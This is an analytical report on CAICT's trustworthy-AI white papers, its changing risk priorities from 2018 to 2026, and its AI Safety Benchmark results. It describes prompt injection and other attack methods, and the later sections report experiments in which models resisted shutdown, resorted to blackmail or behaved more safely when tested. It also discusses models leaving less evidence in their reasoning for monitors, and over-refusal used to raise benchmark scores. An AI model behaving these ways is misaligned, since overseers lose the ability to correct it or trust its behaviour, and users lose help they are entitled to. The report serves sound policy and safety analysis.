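The white paper also makes recommendations beyond engineering, including a call for more legislation. This would bring work to CAICT itself, which helps ministries draft laws.

The white paper also proposes commercial AI insurance. An insurer would have to estimate how likely a system is to fail before setting a price, so a company with good test results and thorough records might pay less. That would give companies a financial reason to invest in reliability and in CAICT's certificates. But insurers need enough past cases to price the risk, and these are hard to gather for a technology that changes every year.

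The third recommendation is to be cautious about research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. CAICT and JD Explore Academy wrote this 16 months before the release of ChatGPT. It is the part of the paper closest to what people now call frontier risk, and it fits poorly with the rest. The five properties suit products such as face recognition and credit scoring, where developers know what the system should do and can test whether it works. Of the five, only "controllable" has much bearing on AGI. It would also be hard to tell whether anyone had followed the advice, since in 2021 a company with no plans for AGI could comply without changing anything.

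### JD's part in writing the agenda

JD was working on trustworthy AI before CAICT published anything with the company. In *Trustworthy AI*, a January 2020 post on JD's corporate blog, Zhou (2020) named six dimensions of trustworthy AI and called the technical ones core focuses of JD's research. Bowen Zhou was then president of JD's cloud and AI business and later became the corresponding author of the JD survey. JD also started early on privacy methods. According to JD Retail Technology, the company's commercial promotion division designed a federated learning platform, 9NFL, in late 2019. JD Tech Talk's *JD Digital Science Unveils Fast Secure Federated Learning Framework* reported that KDD, a leading data-mining conference, had accepted two JD techniques in 2020, one for federated learning and one for homomorphic encryption. JD had already built federated learning technology when the white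 paper it co-wrote recommended more federated learning in 2021.

The JD survey was also under way well before the white paper appeared. According to its references, the researchers looked up one web page on 22 January 2021, several on 20 February, and one on 9 July, the day the white paper came out. So the white paper's publication can't have prompted the survey. But the researchers kept revising the survey afterwards, and it cites work from 2022, so a passage that resembles the white paper may be older or newer than the white paper.

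The three lists of what makes AI trustworthy overlap a good deal.

| Topic | Zhou, January 2020 | CAICT and JD Explore Academy, July 2021 | Li and colleagues, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Robustness | Reliable and controllable | Robustness; generalisation |
| Openness | Explainability | Transparent and explainable | Explainability; transparency |
| Privacy | Not listed | Data protection | Privacy protection |
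| Responsibility | Accountability | Clear responsibility | Accountability |
| Fairness | Fairness | Diversity and inclusiveness | Fairness |
| Repeatable results | Reproducibility | Not listed | Reproducibility |
| Human values | Value alignment | Not listed | In a table of methods, but not among the eight main aspects |

All five of the white paper's properties have a counterpart in the JD survey, and four have one in Zhou's post. The survey also makes the white paper's main complaint, that there are plenty of principles but companies need help putting them into practice. On this evidence, CAICT did not steer JD towards robustness, explainability or federated learning, because JD was already working on them.

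Showing that JD steered CAICT is much harder, because both could have taken the list from abroad. Zhou did not present his six dimensions as JD's invention; he wrote in 2020 that the international community already agreed on them. MacroPolo's comparison with Deloitte and the OECD also suggests a foreign source. Li and colleagues draw on the same international material, including the EU's ethics guidelines. Their main text and 394 references never mention CAICT or AIIA, but that means little, because an English-language survey for engineers had no particular reason to cite a Chinese policy paper.

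The differences between the texts are more informative. Li and colleagues recommend neither AI insurance nor caution about AGI. They say large pre-trained models such as GPT-3 may lead to a more general form of AI and ask researchers to study the effects carefully, but they see this as much as an opportunity as a risk. On law, Zhou was relaxed in 2020. He thought AI would need regulation, but pointed out that American seatbelt rules came some 60 years after the Ford Model T and that people benefited from cars in the meantime. Li and colleagues want companies to help develop standards and regulations. The white paper's call for more legislation seems more likely to have come from CAICT, a ministry's institute, than from JD, a retailer. JD probably contributed technical knowledge while CAICT shaped the policy advice, with both working from foreign frameworks. Drafts of the white paper could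 confirm or refute this, but neither institution appears to have published any.

The white paper and the survey may also have come from different groups within JD. The white paper's co-author was JD Explore Academy, which JD set up in 2021 to study six fields, including AI, quantum computing and ethics, according to *Top AI Scholar Heads JD Explore Academy* (2021) on the company's blog. Its director, Dacheng Tao, is not among the survey's authors. In a keynote listed in City University of Hong Kong's *Keynote Speeches*, he said fatal road accidents, privacy breaches and discrimination scandals had undermined public confidence in deep learning. The white paper lists similar risks. The white paper and the survey could resemble each other because colleagues shared drafts, or because two groups in one company read the same literature.

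JD is also an unusual case, because CAICT is unlikely to choose a co-author that has done no work on the subject. Smaller companies may therefore have learned more from the white paper than JD did. According to BestHub, a site that republishes Chinese technical articles, CAICT released its 2023 white paper on trustworthy AI jointly with Tsinghua University and another large company, the financial technology firm Ant Group.

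## How CAICT's stated priorities changed from 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, CAICT's advice to industry shifted from protecting image classifiers against attackers to managing language models throughout their working life. It began to cover models that deceive people or resist shutdown only towards the end of that period. JD was one of many companies that helped CAICT write about AI risk.

### Attack and defence, 2018 to 2022

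CAICT's security institute published a white paper on AI security on 18 September 2018. It listed six kinds of risk, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders as cybersecurity, data, algorithmic, information, societal and national security. The risks range from backdoors in machine-learning software to unemployment and military use. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, the institute also promoted AI as a security tool for detecting network intruders, censoring content and monitoring public opinion.

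The institute thought that China's AI industry emphasised applications over foundations and that security research lagged. It wanted more support for research institutes, AI companies and cybersecurity companies to study attacks and defences, along with shared libraries of test samples and third-party assessment. It also recommended work on Chinese chips, sensors and basic algorithms. It hoped that international research on problems such as robustness would help AI move "from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence". Three years later, CAICT and JD Explore Academy urged caution on general intelligence. DigiChina's abridged text credits no companies.

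By December 2020 companies were helping to write the advice. 魏, 魏 and colleagues (2020), in *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）*, presented a safety framework that the same institute had drafted with Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, the AI security start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau. They complained that companies invested little in AI safety and that most techniques had not left the laboratory. They wanted to suggest directions for research as well as help companies build up their defences in a sensible order. For the order they adapted a 2015 cybersecurity model with five levels, each harder to reach than the one before and with a smaller return on the money spent:

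1. **Architecture.** Developers design safety into the system, for example by training it on hostile inputs or by making a self-driving car hand control back to the driver in danger.
2. **Passive defence.** The company adds protection from outside, such as a detector for hostile inputs.
3. **Active defence.** Specialists watch the running system and respond to incidents.
4. **Threat intelligence.** The specialists collect information about attackers and use it to update the defences.
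5. **Counter-attack.** The company traces attackers and takes legal action.

They said that existing techniques supported only architecture and passive defence, and that the other three levels needed joint research by universities and industry. This is the closest CAICT came to a research agenda with identified gaps.

魏 and colleagues listed eight active research topics and traced seven of them, including attacks with hostile inputs and federated learning, to American researchers. They credited the eighth, the search for flaws in open-source machine-learning software, to 360, one of the companies drafting the framework. They counted 37 published flaws in Google's TensorFlow, of which 360 had found 24. They also cited RealSafe, a platform for testing image-recognition models, and a deepfake detection service from Baidu and RealAI. So the companies were helping to write a research agenda that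 covered work they had already done.

CAICT reproduced the framework in its general AI white paper, *人工智能白皮书（2022 年）* (April 2022). The paper sorted risks into technical weaknesses, strains on existing law (such as liability for self-driving cars), and damage to ethics and social order. It recommended technical research on stability (meaning resistance to attack), explainability, privacy and fairness. A year later, CAICT researcher Wang (2023) presented the same four topics in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* as "four rulers" for judging trustworthiness, and credited them to a talk by Dacheng Tao, the director of JD Explore Academy. CAICT may have learned the list from JD, although the topics were common in the field.

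CAICT also wanted researchers to study how these properties conflict, and to secure the whole system, including its operating system, libraries and hardware. It proposed grading AI systems into nine classes, based on three degrees of autonomy and three levels of danger. It credited Huawei and Baidu with tools for testing stability, and Megvii, Tencent and several American companies with internal governance rules. CAICT treated very large pre-trained models mainly as a technical achievement. It expected them to keep growing and called them a useful step towards more general AI.

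### Large models and new co-authors

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in 2023 CAICT wrote about large models with companies building them. It released a joint paper with Tsinghua University and Ant Group in Shanghai on 7 July, according to *2023 Trusted AI White Paper*, a post by Ant's technology arm, AntTech. One chapter of the joint paper covers the older topics of robustness, explainability, fairness and privacy. The next applies them to generative models, with sections on attacks, security risks and fairness. Another describes tools and frameworks for testing.

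环球网's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0” 可实现用生成式能力检测生成式模型* (2023) reported that Ant and Tsinghua launched such a tool, a testing platform called Yijian 2.0, at a trustworthy AI forum on the same day. It uses one generative model to elicit unsafe answers from another and produces a report for the developer. Ant grouped the hundreds of risks the platform covers under data security, content security and ethics. CAICT uses the same three headings to describe its AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched nine months after Yijian 2.0. CAICT may have got the headings from Ant, or both may have taken them from what regulators were asking for.

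The second paper of that year was SenseTime and CAICT's *大模型可信赖研究报告（2023 年）* (2023), a December report on trustworthy large models. It draws on interviews with companies that supply models and companies that use them, and credits Ant, Alibaba and Baidu as contributors. Its preface lists the risks as security flaws, privacy leaks, attacks, bias, and infringement and misuse. CAICT's institute for cloud computing and big data co-wrote the report. The security institute had written the 2018 and 2020 papers, and a separate AI institute wrote the 2024 risk report, so some of the changes in emphasis may reflect a change of authors within CAICT.

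### Inherent and derivative risks

CAICT's December 2024 report on risk governance divided AI risks into inherent and derivative ones. Inherent risks are faults within the system: badly labelled or poisoned training data, models that nobody can explain or that attackers can steal, and flaws in software and infrastructure. Derivative risks arise from the system's use, and CAICT grouped them by who is harmed. People and organisations may lose private data or money, countries may face disinformation and job losses, and humanity as a whole may face higher energy use or easier access to nuclear and biological weapons.

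An inherent fault can lead to a derivative harm. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on old emails without removing the home addresses. The addresses in the training data are an inherent fault. If the model gives one to a stranger, the leak is a derivative harm, which the company could have prevented by cleaning the data. But derivative harms can also happen when a system works perfectly. CAICT cites a Hong Kong fraud in which criminals used deepfakes to steal HK$200 million, and a better deepfake model would have made the fraud easier.

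Most of the individual risks had been on the 2018 list, but CAICT's expectations of companies changed more. In 2020 魏 and colleagues limited their framework to inherent safety and left harm from misuse mainly to law and regulators. In 2024 CAICT asked companies to look for derivative risks too, monitor how people use their systems and consider effects on society. It credited Baidu with deepfake detection and watermarks, and Alibaba and SenseTime with the tools already mentioned. It also cited OpenAI's image detector, Google's security framework and Microsoft's automated red-teaming software.

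### The 2024 cycle

The 2024 report also contains a procedure. CAICT first asks a company to appoint a risk team with legal and technical staff, train its employees and check its suppliers. The company then goes through three steps:

1. **Identify.** A red team attacks the system while a blue team defends it. The company also watches for new methods of attack and collects users' complaints.
2. **Assess.** The company estimates how likely each harm is and how much damage it would do, then compares the result with what it is prepared to accept. A risk far above that level gets high priority, one close to it medium, and one far below it low.
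3. **Respond.** If the company cannot soon reduce a serious high-priority risk, it postpones or cancels the system. It reduces risks that are cheap to reduce, and accepts and monitors minor ones. It can insure itself against large financial losses that do little harm to society, an option that recalls the 2021 proposal for AI insurance.

Afterwards the company measures the risk that remains and starts again.

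CAICT leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, within the law and industry standards. So two companies could follow the procedure faithfully, get identical test results, and make different decisions about whether to postpone a product. The assessment is also least reliable for the most serious risks. CAICT's recommendations for 2024 included estimating probabilities, but in January 2026 it conceded that the probability of someone using AI to make biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate.

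### Management and technology in the 2026 framework

In its January 2026 report, which it describes as a blue paper, CAICT arranged its advice in a grid it calls "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The two rows are management and technology, and the three columns are the stages at which a company may handle a model.

| | Development | Deployment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Set limits on risk and assess likely effects at the start of a project | Prefer local hosting in sensitive sectors and test the whole installation before launch | Build risk checks into daily work and complete the state's assessments |
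| Technology | Clean the data, train the model to answer safely, and test it | Secure the servers and code, and filter prompts and answers | Control access, label AI-generated content and monitor for incidents |

A company's options depend on its stage. For example, a bank that downloads an open model cannot clean the data the developer trained it on. CAICT notes that such a company can only add protection afterwards, such as a filter or its own database of reliable documents. The management row covers coordination within companies. CAICT observes that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business unit, which struggles to coordinate the engineering, legal and IT departments.

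CAICT recommends three methods for safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers. In direct preference optimisation, they give it pairs of safe and unsafe answers and train it to prefer the safe ones. In group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a scoring model grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers also use these methods to make models more capable, so a company that adopts them for safety may need better examples and scoring more than new research.

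CAICT thanks a more varied group of companies than before. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu appear again, along with China Mobile, China Unicom, the Postal Savings Bank, a medical data company and a coal research institute. One chapter covers practice in finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecommunications. By 2026, CAICT was addressing companies that buy or adapt models as much as those that build them.

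### Hallucination as a worked example

A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. CAICT did not discuss hallucination by name in its 2024 report. In 2026 it reported that its own AI institute had measured false output in more than 10 percent of cases for language models and more than 30 percent for models that also handle images. CAICT doubts that developers can eliminate the problem, because a language model generates probable text from patterns in its training data without really understanding it.

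Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to answer doctors' questions about drugs. In the terms used in 2024, the model's tendency to invent facts is an inherent risk, and a patient who receives the wrong dose suffers a derivative harm. If the assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, 10 percent contain a falsehood, and one falsehood in 50 would lead a doctor who believed it to give the wrong treatment, then 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2 answers a day are dangerous. If the hospital will accept only one a month, the risk has high priority, and the hospital must reduce it or do without the assistant.

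The 2026 framework divides the work of reducing it:

- **During development**, CAICT wants tests for two kinds of hallucination. A factual one conflicts with the world, as when the model doubles the maximum dose of a drug, and testers find it by checking a reference work. An unfaithful one conflicts with what the user supplied, as when the model overlooks a penicillin allergy in the patient's notes. The reference work would not help there, so testers compare the answer with the notes.
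- **During deployment**, the hospital can add retrieval-augmented generation, which CAICT reports that medical institutions are already trying. Software searches a trusted medical library and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The hospital can also add a filter that blocks questions outside the assistant's field.
- **During use**, staff report mistakes, and the hospital updates the library and repeats the tests. Its managers need to have settled beforehand who can switch the assistant off.

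If retrieval cuts the share of false answers from 10 to 2 percent, the hospital still gets 0.4 dangerous answers a day, or 12 in a 30-day month. That is a big improvement, but it is still 12 times what the hospital said it would accept. The hospital could limit the assistant to finding passages for doctors to read themselves, which gives the model fewer chances to invent something.

A developer that follows this advice will build better test sets, and a hospital will build a better library, but neither has to study why models hallucinate. CAICT's advice on hallucination could therefore change a good deal of company engineering with little effect on basic research.

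### Agents, deception and shutdown

The 2024 report mentioned agents mainly as an example of technology moving faster than governance. In 2026 CAICT described specific weaknesses in agent systems. For example, some software for building agents accepts any request that seems to come from the same computer, so an attacker who can send such a request may be able to run code on that computer. CAICT recommends that companies verify agents' identities, restrict what they may do, and assess the effects on users and on the other apps an agent operates. Its examples include an OpenAI feature that pauses an agent working in an email or bank account when the user stops watching.

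Models that resist their operators are a newer subject. In 2020 魏 and colleagues warned that a system could damage its surroundings if its designer gave it the wrong objective, but such a system would not be disobeying orders. In 2026 CAICT described models that disobey their operators. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 prevented its own shutdown in 7 of 100 trials despite instructions to allow it. Citing an American education-technology magazine, CAICT also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of a test in which it faced shutdown. CAICT also cites the paper *Evaluation Faking*, which found that some models behave more safely under test than in ordinary use.

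CAICT cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and LASR Labs for ways to detect deception and monitor a model's reasoning. Every organisation it names as a source of experiments or tests on deception or shutdown is Western. The same report contains CAICT's own hallucination figures, but no CAICT experiments on deception or shutdown. CAICT has added a "frontier" part to its benchmark, but the report contains no results from it.

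Chinese institutions can do such experiments. A month after CAICT's report, Shanghai AI Lab published its own assessment of frontier risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues examined cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control, and tested ways to reduce these dangers. A Chinese developer that wants to study deception would get more help from their paper than from CAICT's summary of foreign work.

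CAICT also gives little practical advice on the new risks. The chapter on five industries contains no measures against deception or resistance to shutdown. CAICT writes in the introduction that the world's attention has moved from broad risks to concrete ones that hold back industrial use, and most of the report follows that priority. In the closing pages, CAICT discusses AI that might surpass human intelligence and calls for research on theory, algorithms and system design to make AI safe from the start. It describes this as a matter for the distant future.

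### Continuity, change and influence

CAICT presents the 2024 report as a continuation of its 2021 white paper with JD and takes the five properties as its guiding principles. Its 2026 priorities still include explainability and data protection, as well as outside testing, which CAICT already recommended in 2018. A company that invested in robustness or privacy after reading the early papers could use most of that work to follow the later ones.

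CAICT mostly added priorities after developments elsewhere. In April 2022 it treated large models mainly as an achievement, and it wrote about their risks at length after ChatGPT's release. Western researchers published experiments on shutdown and blackmail in 2025, and CAICT reported them in January 2026. Even its 2022 proposal to grade AI systems cited existing plans in the EU, the United States, Canada and China, so CAICT was refining an idea that regulators already had.

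This sequence supports the view that CAICT adapts foreign practice, at least when choosing research topics. The companies seem to have had more influence on tools and tests. 360, RealAI and Ant all had relevant products by the time they helped CAICT write about the subject. As with JD, their part in the drafting makes it unlikely that CAICT set their priorities, though it doesn't prove that they set CAICT's.

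In 2020, 魏 and colleagues identified three of their five levels as lacking research, which would have been the best chance to see CAICT lead. CAICT does not use those levels in its 2026 framework or report whether anyone filled the gaps. It contributed more by turning other people's research into instructions, which fits its account of shared tools. Those instructions are probably most useful to companies that buy or adapt models, such as banks and coal companies.

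## The AI safety tests and their results

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark can direct research more precisely than its white papers, because developers whose models fail learn what to fix. They can try again in the next round, although a quick fix may be enough to pass.

### How the benchmark works

CAICT writes in its January 2026 report that it launched the tests with more than 30 other organisations, but it does not list them. If they included developers, some may have helped write the questions used to test their own models.

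Companies can volunteer their models for testing, and CAICT invited companies to register for the 2026 tests. CAICT can also test some models without the developer's help, because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download.

In most such tests, a tester sends the model prompts, records the answers and counts how many are unacceptable. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a comparable test, AILuminate, run by the international industry group MLCommons. In AILuminate, other AI models judge each answer against written guidelines, and the tested system receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. CAICT publishes rates of harmful or false output and, in one case, four levels of risk. Its January 2026 report describes the questions, but not who or what judges the answers and not what score a model needs for a certificate.

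The choice of judge can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. The judge catches 45 of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 950 harmless answers, or about 48. The tester then reports a harmful rate of about 9 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. A stricter or more careless judge would give the same model a different score. CAICT acknowledges in the January report that results from different institutions are hard to compare more generally, because the industry has not agreed on test methods, data or measures.

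### From 500,000 questions to version 2.0

In December 2024, CAICT described a collection of more than 500,000 test inputs covering prohibited content, information leaks and social ethics. The collection had more than 80 prompt templates for attacks and dozens of attack methods that combined images with text.

CAICT calls the first group "bottom lines and red lines" (底线红线). *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, suggests what this group may contain. Some of its requirements would be familiar abroad, but it also has guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. A Chinese model can therefore fail a content test for answering such questions too frankly, as well as for being dangerous.

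An attack template is a reusable wrapper for a forbidden question. If a tester puts each of 1,000 forbidden questions into 80 templates, the result is 80,000 attack prompts that still cover only 1,000 questions. The size of a test set is therefore a poor measure of the range of harms in it. According to CAICT's 2024 report, an early MLCommons test had 43,000 prompts. CAICT had more than ten times as many, but it didn't necessarily test for ten times as many dangers.

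By January 2026 CAICT counted more than 1 million test items, over 30 types of risk and over 20 methods of attack. The last figure is not necessarily a cut from 80, since several templates can use the same method. CAICT names three of the methods:

- **Adversarial attacks** alter the input, sometimes in ways that a person would hardly notice, so that the model responds wrongly.
- **Inducement** coaxes the model towards a harmful answer through the way the attacker frames the request.
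- **Prompt injection** slips the attacker's own instructions into the text that the model processes, for example on a web page, in the hope that the model will follow them.

CAICT had also reorganised the benchmark in 2025. Version 2.0 has five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. The first two roughly continue the 2024 design, which tested what a model would say and whether an attacker could make it say something worse. The application and scenario dimensions fit CAICT's growing interest in companies that deploy models in particular industries. The frontier dimension may have had little content at first. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, dates the benchmark's expansion to frontier risks to 10 February 2026, a month after CAICT's report.

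### The first rounds

The first round, in April 2024, covered a wide range of topics. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Jeffrey Ding recalls that they included "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". "Appeal for power" is probably what others translate as "appeals for rights", since the Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because a chatbot that asks for legal rights may only be repeating science fiction, while a chatbot trying to gain power is a classic concern about loss of control.

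Under either translation, questions of this kind measure a model's statements about itself. Suppose a model fails because it answers that AI deserves to vote, and it passes the next round after its developer trains it on a few hundred examples of answers that reject the idea. The developer would have learned nothing about whether the model would interfere with its own shutdown. To find that out, the developer would have to give the model a task and the means to interfere, as Palisade Research did with OpenAI's o3.

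For the fourth quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, including DeepSeek-VL-Chat. The tests covered prompt injection and other attacks. According to ChinAI, CAICT did not say publicly which company received which score.

The next update came out on 8 May 2025 and covered only hallucination. CAICT summarized the hallucination rates as more than 10 percent for language models and more than 30 percent for multimodal ones. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* adds results for fifteen models, which varied widely but were all above 10 percent.

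These rates apply to CAICT's questions, and a tester who wants to tell good models from bad ones will choose questions that models tend to get wrong. A model that invents facts in 15 percent of test answers may do so far less often when people ask it for recipes. The summary also leaves out the most useful information, which is each model's rate. A hospital couldn't use "more than 10 percent" to choose between a model with a rate of 11 percent and one with a rate of 40 percent.

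Developers had good reason to reduce hallucination before CAICT measured it, because customers complain about false answers. CAICT could claim credit for lower hallucination rates in later rounds of its tests only if other hallucination tests didn't show the same drop.

### The coding tests of July 2025

CAICT's most informative published results concern models that write software. In July 2025 it released an assessment of fifteen such models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It published the full results that November.

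The test set has more than 15,000 items, according to the January 2026 report. CAICT started from how people use coding models and created risky samples from code in real open-source projects, then applied attack methods to turn them into malicious instructions. The set covers nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods, which make 1,638 possible combinations. If the items are spread evenly, each combination has about nine, which is enough to find broad weaknesses but too few to show much about a single combination.

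*AI Safety in China* reports that CAICT tested models on three kinds of task, looking for both malfunction, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware.

| Task | Example of the danger | What CAICT found |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | A person describes an attack in words and asks for a program | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts |
| Code to code | A person asks the model to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose | The models resisted in 53.7 percent of cases |
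| Code to text | The model explains code wrongly | Some errors, with less potential for misuse |

CAICT also found that the models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, and that 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The newsletter does not make clear which outputs the 9.5 percent covers. Suppose non-experts make 1,000 attempts and get working attack code in 327 of them. The figure would mean 95 dangerous programs if it covers all outputs, or about 31 if it covers only the working attack code, and either number is too high for a product that anyone can download.

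CAICT rated one of the fifteen models a controllable risk, its mildest level, three low, nine medium and two high. It did not name the two high-risk models, but ChinAI reproduces their detailed scores. At least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated a medium or high risk, because only four of the fifteen did better than medium. No similar conclusion is possible for DeepSeek or Zhipu, whose models could all have been among the best or the worst.

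All fifteen models were open, so CAICT may have tested them as downloaded, without the filters that a company can add to its own online service. If so, the results are better evidence of what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy than of how the companies' own products behave.

This round gave developers a better reason to do research than the questions about power or humanity, because most of the models did poorly and the harm was concrete. The problem is also hard to solve with a filter, since a security engineer testing a company's defences may ask for the same program as a thief. A developer that refuses both loses a customer, so it needs to tell them apart or limit what the program can do.

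Better models also make weak safeguards more dangerous. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from five months earlier, and called its performance on safeguards and security mixed. CAICT's 2025 ratings covered four earlier Zhipu models, so they are weak evidence about the company's current products.

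### DeepSeek R1 and the 200 percent rise

One test result is for a named model, the full version of DeepSeek's R1. CAICT tested it jointly with Ant Group, which had launched its own testing platform in 2023. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. According to ChinAI, 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, and CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

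Reasoning models create a new risk because their working can contain sensitive material that the final answer omits. Older tests had only an answer to check. Suppose a model's working touches on sensitive material in 60 of 1,000 test prompts, and the model drops that material from its final answer in 50 of those cases. A tester who reads only the answers finds 10 of the 60 problems, but users who can see the working see all of them.

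A developer could respond by hiding the model's reasoning from users, filtering it, or training the model to keep sensitive material out of it. Hiding and filtering are ordinary product engineering. Training is riskier because CAICT also recommends reading a model's reasoning to detect deception. A model trained this way may still behave as before but leave less evidence in its reasoning for a monitor to find. Training could therefore improve a company's result on this test while making its models harder to supervise.

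Ding also quotes a finding about an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which "showed a 200% surge in harmful content output rates under inducement attacks". This means that the rate tripled, but it doesn't show how high the rate was before or during the attacks. Harmful answers could have risen from 2 to 6 per 100 prompts, in which case the model still resists most attacks, or from 30 to 90, in which case it has almost no protection left. The starting rate can't have been higher than one in three, because the tripled rate can't exceed 100 percent.

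It is also unclear what CAICT compared. It may have compared the model with and without attacks, which would show only that the attacks work. Or it may have compared the new model with an older one under the same attacks, which would suggest that reasoning models are easier to manipulate. Only the second result would give developers a reason to study how reasoning affects safety.

### The 2026 round and its certificates

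For 2026 CAICT offered a much wider range of tests. ChinAI lists five categories with examples.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Coding models |
| Platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| Applications | AI smartphones |
| AI used for security | How far agents can automate security work |
| Infrastructure | An "AI coding autonomy rate" |

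Of these examples, only the first tests a model for danger. The fourth measures how useful AI is to a security team, which counts as *anquan* in Chinese but not as AI safety in English. The fifth could measure either how much code an AI writes without help or how much of the code is domestic, since "autonomy" in Chinese technology policy often means independence from foreign suppliers. A phone maker and a model developer could each earn a certificate from this programme for almost unrelated work.

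CAICT scheduled the tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates afterwards. How much a certificate tells buyers depends on the test, and they may not know which test a company took. MLCommons warns that a good grade on its own benchmark means a system presents a lower risk than a reference group of current models, within the scope of the test, and "not that it is risk free". The same caution applies to a CAICT certificate.

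CAICT is open about wanting its tests to affect how companies build products. In a 2026 call for entries to an assessment of AI customer-service platforms, which is not a safety test, CAICT asked companies to help apply its requirements in product development as well as in evaluation. This is good evidence that CAICT tries to influence product development through its tests, but it doesn't show that CAICT succeeds.

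### Regular updates without names

In mid-2025 Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated. The organisers of SuperCLUE-Safety had last added models in January 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had not updated the page for their benchmark, Flames, since December 2023. CAICT was publishing new results every quarter. ChinAI called CAICT's benchmark "the clear standout in terms of regular updates". Ding attributes the regular updates partly to AIIA, which helps CAICT get companies to take part.

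Ding also thought at the time that the tests were becoming narrower, because the latest update covered only hallucination. He withdrew this claim in 2026 after reading the coding results, but added that most of the results reported by CAICT are anonymous.

CAICT hasn't explained the anonymity in its January 2026 report, but a plausible reason is that it needs companies to keep volunteering, and developers that expect a bad score will stay away if they are going to be named. CAISI works for a foreign government and can download GLM-5.2, so it doesn't need Z.ai's goodwill. CAICT could also download open models, so the need for volunteers is a weaker explanation for its decision not to name the two high-risk coding models, unless it feared that their developers would withdraw from other tests.

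Anonymous results weaken a company's incentive to improve. A company that does well can advertise its certificate, but doing badly doesn't hurt its reputation, and customers can't put pressure on it because they don't know how it did. It may still act on its score if CAICT shares the details privately, and a conscientious safety team might find a private report more useful than a ranking.

Anonymity also makes CAICT's influence very hard to measure. Suppose two models give harmful answers in 30 and 10 percent of cases, for an average of 20 percent. A year later, CAICT again tests two models, and the average is 12 percent. The developer of the worse model may have fixed failures that CAICT found, or it may have dropped out and been replaced by a safer competitor. An outsider needs the names to know which happened. Regular anonymous results can show that Chinese models have improved without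 showing that CAICT contributed.

### What a company gains from a good result

A certificate is probably most useful to companies that sell to cautious customers. A bank or hospital that can't test a model itself may rely on CAICT's assessment, which helps a small, little-known developer more than it helps Alibaba. But small developers also have the least capacity for research, so they are more likely to copy known methods than to develop new ones.

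CAICT describes the benchmark as a way to help companies stay within the bottom lines and red lines of compliance. A developer that trains its model to avoid prohibited political content will do better on CAICT's content tests and be better prepared for the regulator's tests, which it is legally required to pass. Taking part therefore requires little extra work, but CAICT's tests also add little to what the regulator already requires.

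A company can also improve its score without making its model much safer, most easily by training it to refuse more requests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 90 of 900 dangerous requests, and its developer trains it to refuse anything that mentions explosives. The number of harmful answers falls to 40, but the model now also refuses to tell a mining engineer how to store explosives safely. A model that refused every question would give no harmful answers and invent no facts, so it would get perfect scores on both content and hallucination. A tester can prevent this by including harmless questions and penalising models that refuse to answer them. CAICT's January 2026 description of the benchmark doesn't mention such a penalty, although the benchmark may have one.

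A developer can make better use of the tests by looking for the causes of its results. For example, it might investigate why its model resists attacks in Python but not in another language, and the cause may be interesting. Whether a company does this depends on how detailed its feedback is and whether it has researchers with time to spare.

### Risks outside the tests

According to AI Safety in China, CAICT sees Chinese and foreign tests as using overlapping methods but covering different topics. Foreign testers tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers tend to focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. The coding tests are an exception, because Western developers also test whether models help with cyberattacks.

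The biggest gap in the published results is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which CAICT's November 2025 report did not discuss. The newsletter described this omission as surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks. CAICT may have good reasons not to publish questions about pathogens, but it could still report how many models refused to answer them, as it did for malware.

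Loss of control is the other large gap. In the same report, CAICT gave it medium-low priority because, although the harm would be very severe, it seemed unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. That is a defensible way to allocate a testing budget, but the estimate of likelihood dates from 2025. CAICT would need tests to check whether it still holds, and had a chance to run them in the frontier expansion of February 2026.

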